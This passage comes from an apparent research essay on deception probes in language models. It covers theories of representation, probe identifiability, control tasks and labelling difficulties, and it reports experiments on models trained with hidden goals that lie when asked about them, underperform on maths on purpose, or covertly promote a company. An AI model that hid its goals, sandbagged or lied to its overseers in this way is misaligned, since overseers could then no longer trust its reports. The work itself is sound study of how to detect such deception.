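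More varied data can solve perfect aliasing, but not this problem. Even if a researcher knew how strongly the state occurred on every possible text, both readings would still fit. Landau and Keren describe a related difficulty about causes. When someone sees a dog, the light reflected from it and the image on the retina also come before the brain state, so we need a reason to say that the state represents the dog and not one of these. A lie can have a similar chain of causes, in which an instruction leads to a dishonest character and then to a choice of false words, and a detector could track any of these.

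One answer, teleosemantics, is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue about applying this idea to neural networks, uses the heart as an analogy. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why ancestors with hearts survived. It keeps that function even when it fails to pump. Likewise, an activation could represent horses if training shaped it to respond to horses, even if it sometimes responds to cows at night.

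For deception, this answer may favour the wider reading. During its first stage of training, a language model learns to predict text, including novels, court transcripts and scam emails. A state that indicated "someone in this text is being deceptive" would help it predict all of these, so responding to a fictional liar would be part of the state's function, not an error. Later training as an assistant could give the same state a narrower function. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to study how training shaped the state, which a probe on the finished model can't show.

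Landau and Keren discuss Donald Davidson's story of Swampman, an exact copy of a person that lightning creates by accident. If content depends on functions that come from history, Swampman's states represent nothing at first, although they work just as the original person's do. Nicholas Shea's theory makes this odd result less severe by allowing a system to acquire functions through learning and feedback. But if randomly chosen weights happened to match a trained model's, the copy would still lack the original's content when first run, and no experiment on its activations could reveal the difference.

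A reader commenting on the dialogue suggests looking at predictions instead. Someone who mistakes a cow for a horse in the dark expects to see a horse when a flashlight comes on. If they expect either animal, "horse or cow at night" fairly describes their state. The same test could apply to a model's response to fiction. After playing a lying character, the model might readily tell the user that the character's statement was false, or it might keep defending the statement as it would defend its own lie. In the second case, the internal state seems to have the same effect in fiction as in real deception.

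This makes content depend partly on what later layers do with the state, but what they do may not fully determine the content either. Harding's tests require researchers to change one property while holding others fixed. She accepts that it may be indeterminate which of two properties a model represents if they are so closely correlated in its training data that nobody can change the information about one without affecting the other.

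### What every model with the same outputs must share

Another way to decide which facts about activations matter is to ask which of them could change without changing the model's output. Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025), in *All or None*, study this for the last activation before a language model predicts a token. The probability of token *y* after text *x* is proportional to

exp(*f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*))

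where *f*(*x*) is the activation and *g*(*y*) is a vector belonging to the token. Two models can have different *f* and *g* but still assign the same probability to every token after every text.

For example, suppose activations have two coordinates, and we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by 3 and divide that of every token vector by 3. Every product *f*(*x*) · *g*(*y*) stays the same, and so does the output. To give the same scores in the new model, the orthogonal probes (1, 1) and (1, −1) must become (1, 1/3) and (1, −1/3). The cosine between them rises from 0 to 0.8, and the angle falls from 90 to 37 degrees, although no score or output has changed.

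Marconato and colleagues prove that, in general, models with the same outputs can differ by an invertible linear transformation of the parts of *f* and *g* that affect the output. The other parts can differ in any way. Suppose the activations had a third coordinate, and every token vector had a 0 there. That coordinate could hold a perfect record of one model's lies and only noise in another model, and the two models' outputs would still be identical.

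Marconato and colleagues say that a model can be linearly probed for a question, such as "Is the text written in English?", if a linear probe on the activation for a text gives the same probabilities as the model's own answers when the question follows the text. The theorem on linear probing applies when the information the probe needs lies in the parts of the activation that affect the output. In that case, either every model with the same outputs can be linearly probed for the question or none can. The guarantee for parallel directions is weaker, because two vectors that are parallel in one model remain parallel in another with the same outputs only within the part that affects the output.

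For deception, the question could be "Was that answer a lie?". The theorem would then cover how the model would reply, and that reply may be false. Separately trained models also never have exactly the same outputs, and the theorem concerns the final activation, whereas deception probes usually use activations from earlier layers. Still, it shows that identical behaviour can guarantee that an accurate linear probe exists without fixing the angles between probes. It doesn't guarantee that such a probe exists for information that doesn't affect the output.

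### Is the choice of direction a convention?

One response is that a feature is whatever the good detectors have in common. On this view, 20 detectors that score every text alike are 20 descriptions of one feature, and choosing one direction to represent it is a convention, like choosing Greenwich as zero longitude. The best argument for this view is the rescaled model, in which the angle between the two probes changed but the outputs and scores did not. It is hard to see how that angle could be a fact about deception.

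Williams and colleagues argue more generally that there need not be a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms and cells without having to decide which level is the real one, and researchers could similarly choose the description that best helps them control outputs or detect deception.

But the rescaling changes the model and its probes together. Suppose the original model's output depends on the sum of the two coordinates, so its later computation matches the probe (1, 1) and ignores (1, −1). After the rescaling, the output depends on the first coordinate plus a third of the second, which matches the transformed probe (1, 1/3). In both models, the output depends on what the first probe detects and not on what the second detects, so this dependence is a fact about the models and not a result of the coordinates chosen.

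Conventions also have to agree in every case. Switching from miles to kilometres never changes which of two towns is farther away, but two probes with the same scores in training can classify new activations in opposite ways. And because of perfect aliasing, what all the good detectors share may not be deception.

There may be a preferred set of directions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that if a sparse system of features exists and the space it describes is rich enough, the system is "rigid". This is a reason to prefer some directions over others, but only if the model has such a system. Marconato and colleagues also note that real models show more parallel structure than identical outputs would require. They suggest that the choice of dimension, the architecture or the training algorithm may favour certain arrangements. If so, the geometry comes partly from training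 and not just from our choice of coordinates.

### Are there several features under one word?

"Deception" might also be a single English word for several things that a model represents separately. The task of predicting text gives some reason to expect this. A thank-you often follows a white lie about a present, whereas a payment or a complaint is more likely to follow a fraudulent invoice. A model that treated the two lies alike would predict both continuations less well. Separate representations would also explain why probes trained on one kind of lie often fail on others.

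Herrmann and Levinstein consider the same possibility for truth. If a model tracked truth in a piecemeal way, they write, it would have beliefs in some sense but no single belief-like representation. Marks and Tegmark found that affirmative and negated statements about cities can have different truth directions, which Herrmann and Levinstein take as weak evidence against uniformity.

If deception is like this, no single direction is the deception feature. The model could still use each of the separate signals, and a detector that adds them up could be reliable. Much of the disagreement between good detectors would come from the labels, because researchers who used different examples of "deception" would have trained their probes to find different things.

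The weakness of this view is that it has no obvious stopping point. White lies can be about presents or about cooking, and the same reasoning would split those too. Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty, because they find more or fewer features depending on researchers' choices, and Williams and colleagues point out that there is no principled basis for preferring one level of detail. Coarser and finer levels could both be real, just as an animal and its organs are. It would help to know whether anything in the network responds to several kinds of lie in the same way. If later layers add up separate signals for flattery and fraud and act on the total, that total is a more general variable.

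Whether a model has a deception feature may also depend on the researchers' methods. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because its purpose is to make a representation useful to the people studying it. They would count a representation as uniform even if it used different layers for different sentences, as long as researchers had a rule that predicted where to look for each kind of belief. By that standard, researchers who found such a rule for deception could start counting several features as one, even though the model hadn't changed.

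### Is talk of representation empty without use?

The most demanding position is that a model doesn't represent deception in any interesting sense until someone shows that it uses the information. Harding notes that activations preserve nearly everything about the input. If decodability were enough, a model would represent almost any property anyone chose to label. Landau and Keren cite a proof by Gröger and colleagues (2026) that the number of possible accidental correlations between activations and properties grows with model size, so the problem is worse for larger models.

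Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that loose talk of representation has become "an utterly vacuous outlook", since it can cover every step between input and output. Yetman gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent something. The state carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto also carries information about which ink the printer had in stock, but a driver using the map does nothing that depends on the ink, so the map doesn't represent the ink for the driver.

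This seems right for what people usually mean by the sentence. Researchers who say that a model has a deception feature are generally trying to explain something about how the model works, and a signal the model doesn't use can't explain that. If all they have is an accurate probe, "deception is decodable from these activations" is true and less misleading.

But use alone doesn't determine what a state represents, because later layers might use a state that means "deception or role-play". Harding's test is also relative to a task. Yetman objects that a map of Toronto should help to explain trips between any two points in the city, not just one. By the same reasoning, a state that a model uses to lie in one game may not represent deception in general. Failing to find use is inconclusive too, because a model might use a state only in situations that the tests didn't include. Interventions can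 also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use, so demonstrating use takes more than one successful experiment.

A detector can be useful even if the model doesn't use what it detects. A thermometer helps to detect infections although fever doesn't cause them. In the same way, a probe could catch lies by detecting a side effect of lying. It would be less robust than a probe that read a signal the model needed in order to lie, because if the model's output doesn't depend on the side effect, further training could remove it without stopping the lying.

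## Which tests could decide between the candidate detectors?

Suppose a researcher has trained a deception probe with the Goldowsky-Dill recipe, has found several others that are just as accurate, and still wants to claim that the model has a deception feature. A reasonable procedure starts with cheap tests and moves on to expensive ones:

1. Compare the probes with untrained probes and with probes trained on random labels.
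2. Collect a varied set of nearly optimal probes instead of one.
3. Find or write cases on which these probes disagree, and label those.
4. Train on every kind of deception but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each kind.
5. Change the activations along each candidate direction, at strengths that have equal side effects.
6. Repeat the tests on models that researchers have trained to deceive.

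### Random labels

Roger's random directions, which averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets, show why the researcher needs an untrained baseline. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, added a second baseline, the control task. They tested how well probes could detect each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

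A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags right and 71.2% of the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the random ones, so its 0.1-point advantage on the real tags may come from a greater ability to memorise. Cutting the network's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% while barely lowering its accuracy on the real ones. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, a related measure that requires less tuning of the probe.

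*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects that a probe's accuracy on random labels may not come from the probe alone. If the activations record which word is present, they help with the control task too. The explanations a control task can rule out therefore depend on what the researcher randomises.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on one model and 0.263 on another, so they detected more than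 position.

The obvious control for a deception probe is to randomise the labels by prompt. Suppose the training data use ten system prompts, five asking for honesty and five for dishonesty. The researcher gives each prompt a random label, trains a control probe, and tests it on new statements under the same ten prompts. If the control probe does well, recognising the prompt is enough to succeed, and only results on new prompts are informative. The researcher could also shuffle the real labels within each prompt. But if every prompt has only one label, the data can't separate deception from the instruction in the prompt. Shuffling then changes nothing, so the control probe is identical to the real one and selectivity is zero.

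High selectivity is weaker evidence than Barez and colleagues suggest. They take it as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property, but a probe for a property that coincides with deception would also be highly selective, because that property is just as unrelated to the random labels. High selectivity also doesn't single out a direction. In Jiang's networks, probes for the odd-or-even task were at least 99.97% accurate and control probes were between 49.8% and 50.2% accurate, yet after Jiang removed the first probe's direction, new probes usually worked nearly as well.

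### Probes that disagree

The researcher can produce more candidates by changing the random seed, the fitting method or the training sample. But these changes may yield similar probes, as when Roger's repeated runs of CCS produced roughly the same direction. Searching directly for candidates that disagree is better. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed an algorithm for this, called DivDis, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*.

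Their running example is a classifier that must tell cows from camels. Every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a classifier could learn the animal or the background. DivDis trains one network with several output "heads", each of which makes its own prediction. It uses labelled training photographs and unlabelled photographs from the setting where the classifier will work, some of which show cows in the desert. Training minimises

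Σᵢ *L*ᵢ + *λ*₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*(*ŷ*ᵢ; *ŷ*ⱼ) + *λ*₂ Σᵢ *D*ᵢ

The first term is each head's loss on the labelled photographs, which keeps every head accurate there. The second is the mutual information between each pair of heads' predictions on the unlabelled photographs, which is zero when one head's answer doesn't help predict the other's. The third penalises a head whose overall share of "cow" answers is far from an expected value. Without it, a head could become independent of the others by calling every unlabelled photograph a cow.

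Lee and colleagues chose independence because rewarding disagreement alone could produce two heads that depend on the same feature but give opposite answers on every unlabelled photograph. The second term penalises constant disagreement as much as constant agreement, because the two heads share the same amount of information in either case.

After training, DivDis ranks the unlabelled photographs by how much the heads disagree, has a person label a few at the top, and keeps the head that gets the most of those right. Lee and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, where every training example showed a waterbird over water or a landbird over land. DivDis with two heads reached 82.4% accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, compared with 34.8% on the same measure for two networks trained separately and averaged. Using labels to choose between two such networks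 gave 36.0%, so most of the improvement came from making the heads differ.

For a deception probe, the language model replaces the shared network and stays fixed, and the heads are linear probes. The labelled data are the original training set, and the unlabelled data are transcripts from the setting where the researcher wants to use the detector. Lee and colleagues count two classifiers as the same if they give the same answers on the unlabelled data, so the researcher would report how many distinct sets of answers the probes give and how often the probes disagree, not how many different directions they have.

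This adaptation has two difficulties. First, when there are fewer examples than dimensions, some linear probe will generally fit all the labels and also give any chosen pattern of answers on the unlabelled examples, even a meaningless one. To guard against this, the researcher can limit the probes to the main axes of variation, then retrain them on a different sample of transcripts. Probes that have found real properties should divide new transcripts in much the same way both times.

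The second difficulty is that the properties of interest may not be independent in the new transcripts. If half the transcripts contain lies, half contain an instruction to lie, and the two labels agree on 80% of them, the labels share about 0.28 bits of information. A perfect lie detector and a perfect instruction detector would incur a penalty, and training might instead produce two less natural probes that are independent. Varying *λ*₁ would show how much the result depends on the assumption of independence.

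### Labelling the disputed cases

When two probes disagree about whether an answer is deceptive, exactly one of them is right, so these cases are the most useful to label. Suppose they disagree on 500 of 10,000 transcripts. A random sample of 50 transcripts would include only two or three disputed ones. If the researcher instead labels 50 disputed transcripts and the first probe is right about 40 of them, its accuracy over all 10,000 is higher by about

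0.05 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.03

or three percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6. This gives the difference between the probes, but not how accurate either one is.

Probes that all track the same wrong property will agree with each other, so the researcher also needs test cases other than those on which the probes disagree. For a probe trained on instructions, the most useful cases are those where the model answers honestly despite being told to lie, or lies without being told to. The trials with rivals in Jayabahu's game were cases of this kind, and they reversed the ranking of a probe that had looked perfect.

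Real examples of deception may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied probes trained on as few as one to ten positive examples. They compared training on equal numbers of positive and negative examples with adding many more negatives (1,750 for recognising spam with Gemma 2 9B, and 340 for recognising dishonest answers on MASK with Llama-3.3-70B). For the five best types of probe, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on MASK. The extra negatives made almost no difference when there were 50 to 150 positives.

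Honest examples can rule out properties that deceptive examples share by chance. Suppose 100 unrelated properties each occur in half of all transcripts. Three deceptive examples would share about 12 of these properties by chance, and a probe trained on those three alone could detect any of the 12. Adding many honest examples rules these properties out, because about half of the honest examples have each one too. But if every deceptive example in the data has a property that no honest example has, such as an instruction to lie, adding more honest examples without it doesn't help. Ruling it out takes a deceptive example without the property or an honest one with it.

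The result therefore reduces labeling effort much more than it reduces the ambiguity. Tyagi and Heimersheim measured their probes' accuracy but did not test which of several coinciding properties the probes detected. When they tested spam probes trained on one to ten positives on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives raised the AUROC by 0.012 but lowered the share of spam caught at a 1% false-alarm rate by three percentage points. Doubling the positives with synthetic spam written by GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling them with real spam, but results got worse at 10 or 20 times the original number. Synthetic copies are likely to keep whatever misleading property the originals share.

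### Left-out kinds and interventions

A researcher who leaves out one kind of deception should also leave out its prompt template and question format, because otherwise a probe may succeed by recognising the format. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested how much variety in the training data matters by fixing the number of examples and varying how many of their 28 sources supplied them. They applied the probes to AI agents that were secretly carrying out a second task. The number of sources changed the average AUROC by at most 0.015 with 15,000 training examples and by at most 0.005 with 39,000.

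We would expect this if the model had a general signal and a few sources were enough to isolate it. But 19 of the 28 sources are existing data with an added follow-up question about the earlier answer, so the sources may differ less than we would assume from their number.

For the interventions, the researcher can match directions by side effect, as Sadeghi and Becker did, and include a random direction for comparison. Since the signal may have several copies, the researcher should also remove the candidates together and train a new probe to check that nothing detectable remains before testing whether the model still lies.

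The table shows what four explanations predict about these tests.

| Explanation | Disputed and specially written cases | Kind of deception left out | Changing the activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal with redundant copies | The probes mostly agree with each other and with the labels | The probes still work | Removing one copy has little effect, but removing all of them reduces every kind of lying |
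| Several signals | Probes trained on different kinds of lie disagree | The probes fail, but a new probe trained on that kind works | Removing one signal reduces only one kind of lying |
| A coinciding property | The probes follow the property when it occurs without lying | The probes work only where the property accompanies lying | Changes affect the property in honest answers too |
| Information present but unused | The probes may agree with the labels | The probes may still work | Removing everything that new probes can detect leaves lying unchanged |

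Real results could fit more than one row. For example, a model might have one signal that it uses and another that it doesn't. The last row also needs caution, because the model could keep lying if the signal survives in a nonlinear form or in a layer the researcher didn't change.

### What did the model believe and intend?

Most of these tests need correct labels. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need. The paper is about strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. To label an answer as strategically deceptive or not, a researcher has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to do.

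A model may give a deceptive-looking answer by something like reflex, much as an opossum plays dead without reasoning about what predators believe. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice may be an example. One transcript can't show whether a model answered by reflex or because of what the listener would think, so researchers can change what the listener seems to believe and check whether the model's behaviour adapts.

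The model may also be playing a role. In one MASK prompt, it plays a secret service agent, and the President asks it about a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but surrounded the lie with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, all except Gemma judged most parts of MASK much less plausible than prompts from real applications.

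Or the prompt may have changed what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. They found it very hard to make Gemini give up this identity, although it almost always dropped its MASK characters when told that it could stop role-playing. They conclude that Gemini's claim to be Qwen may be sincere. If so, a researcher would be wrong to label it a lie because Gemini says something else without the prompt.

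Labels can also miss deception. In another MASK scenario, a church assistant admits there are rodents in the building but invents reassuring details, including a pest-control company. MASK labels this response honest because the admission matches the one fact it checks.

Such errors can determine which probe scores best. If the labels count every dishonest character as deceptive, a probe that detects role-play could score best on the disputed cases. Labelling more cases by the same rule would then make the researcher more confident in the wrong probe.

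Smith and colleagues explain that a language model's beliefs are hard to infer from its behavior because its goals are also uncertain and, in a conversation, its only actions are words. We can usually work out what an animal believes from what it does because we can guess what it wants, such as food or safety. Asking the model what it believes is unreliable if it is keeping up a lie. Agents that use tools give better evidence because their actions may contradict what they say.

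Some cases are easy to label because the model's written reasoning includes a plan to mislead. But researchers who use only such cases can't tell whether their detector works on deception that the model doesn't write down. Smith and colleagues also point out that even correctly labelled cases might not share an internal signal. A chess program may often play a certain tactic because its search keeps finding good moves of that kind, without containing anything that represents the tactic. Deception could likewise be a regular pattern in behaviour with no common internal cause.

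### Models with secrets from training

Training a model to hold a secret gives researchers more control over what it knows. For *Did you lie*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute trained 13 models of seven types, including one that assumes the user is a woman and denies knowing the user's gender. They kept only training examples in which the model's reasoning mentioned the secret. They checked whether the secret affected unrelated tasks, such as choosing between masculine and feminine forms in a French translation. The models meant to assume a gender did so in 60% of such cases when built on one base model and 78% when built on another.

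This check is partly circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says requires another way to detect the lie. Smith and colleagues add that even after training a belief into a model, researchers still need to test whether the model holds it. Training could instead produce a reflex that gives the right answers on the tests.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by looking for statements that the model believes are false, whatever its intentions. They count a model as believing something if the context contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it once a small change to the prompt removes the pressure to say otherwise, or if the model has learned training data that it could fit well only by treating the statement as true. The last condition applies to their hidden-goal models and is the most open to the objection about reflexes.

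Hollinsworth and colleagues asked eight models built on Qwen3.6-27B, including the seven types from *Did you lie*, whether they had a particular goal. Sometimes the goal was the model's own, so denying it was a lie, and sometimes it was another model's, so denying it was honest. The same question and denial could therefore be a lie from one model and the truth from another. They kept the lies in which the model's reasoning revealed the goal, then deleted the reasoning before applying the probe. They added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and subtracted the probe's score for "No" from its score for "Yes".

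The table compares two types of probe with the models' self-reports, measured by how much more likely each model was to answer "No" than "Yes" to that question. The linear probe averages the scores from several layers, and the axial probe is a small network that combines information from many layers and tokens. The last two columns show the share of lies caught when the threshold flags at most 2% of honest denials.

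| Hidden goal or belief | AUROC, linear probe | AUROC, axial probe | AUROC, self-report | Lies caught, axial probe | Lies caught, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect animals | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Praise Anthropic researchers' work | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invent citations | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Promote itself | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
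| Underperform in maths | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| User is a woman | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| User is a man | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
| Promote Bird Labs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |

The three median AUROCs are almost the same, but the detectors perform very differently on individual models. The axial probe catches six times as many lies as self-report on one model and fewer than half as many on two others, so the choice of detector matters more than the medians suggest. These differences also suggest that the probes don't simply repeat the self-reports, although the probes have no overall advantage over asking the model.

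The choice of detector also affected what two research groups concluded about the same models. On the seven types from *Did you lie*, the best probe in that evaluation had a median AUROC of 0.75, while the axial probe reached 0.94 in a similar comparison. Hollinsworth and colleagues used different training data, and they estimate that the probe's design explains between about half and all of the gap, depending on the layer used for the simpler probe.

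### One line in the prompt

The eighth model, which Hollinsworth and colleagues trained themselves, gives the cleanest comparison. It promotes a fictional cloud provider, Bird Labs, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. For free users, it should behave like the original model. On questions about renting computer chips, it recommended Bird Labs to enterprise customers in 158 of 159 cases and never to free users. When asked, it denied the goal to both groups every time, so whether the denial is a lie depends on a single line in the prompt.

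For enterprise customers, the axial probe separated denials of this goal from honest denials of other goals with an AUROC of 0.997. At the same threshold, it flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. The wording of the denial can't explain that difference. But the AUROC for free users was 0.745. Both kinds of denial were true for them, so a perfect lie detector should have scored about 0.5. The subject of the question may have influenced the scores, or the goal may have remained partly active.

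The probe could also be detecting an active goal rather than a lie about it, since the two occur together for enterprise customers. A password that makes the model confess could separate the two explanations. It worked in 99 of 100 tests with enterprise customers. A probe for lying should give these confessions low scores, while a probe for an active goal should give them high ones.

The maths model is a case where the labels are uncertain. Hollinsworth and colleagues give two reasons to think the model didn't believe it was underperforming. First, the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they put an example of the model's deliberately poor maths in the previous turn. Second, they used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and it also did worst on this model.

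Neither result is decisive. The example may have reminded the model of its goal, but it also put evidence of the goal in the text, so the probe no longer had to rely on the model's self-knowledge. The oracle's AUROC of 0.80 suggests that the activations held more information about these lies than the probe extracted, but the oracle also had access to more of the activations. Researchers should check the models' beliefs before they see the probe's scores, because questioning the labels only when a probe does badly will make the probe look better than it is.

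### Comparing detectors through games

Smith and colleagues suggest one way to compare detectors without labelling individual answers. Two equally skilled players compete in a game where lying can help, and only one has a lie detector. If the detector works, that player should win more than half the games. Repeating the contest with each candidate detector would show which helps most. A win rate of 55% would be two standard errors above chance after about 400 games.

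In Werewolf, some players have a secret role that gives them a reason to lie, so a probe could help by detecting the role rather than any lies. Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing on variations of the game and related games. Current models may also struggle to lie without writing out their reasoning first, and a player who could read that reasoning might not need a probe. Even if one detector clearly did best, that would only show that it is the most useful in games of that kind. The lying model may not use that detector's direction.
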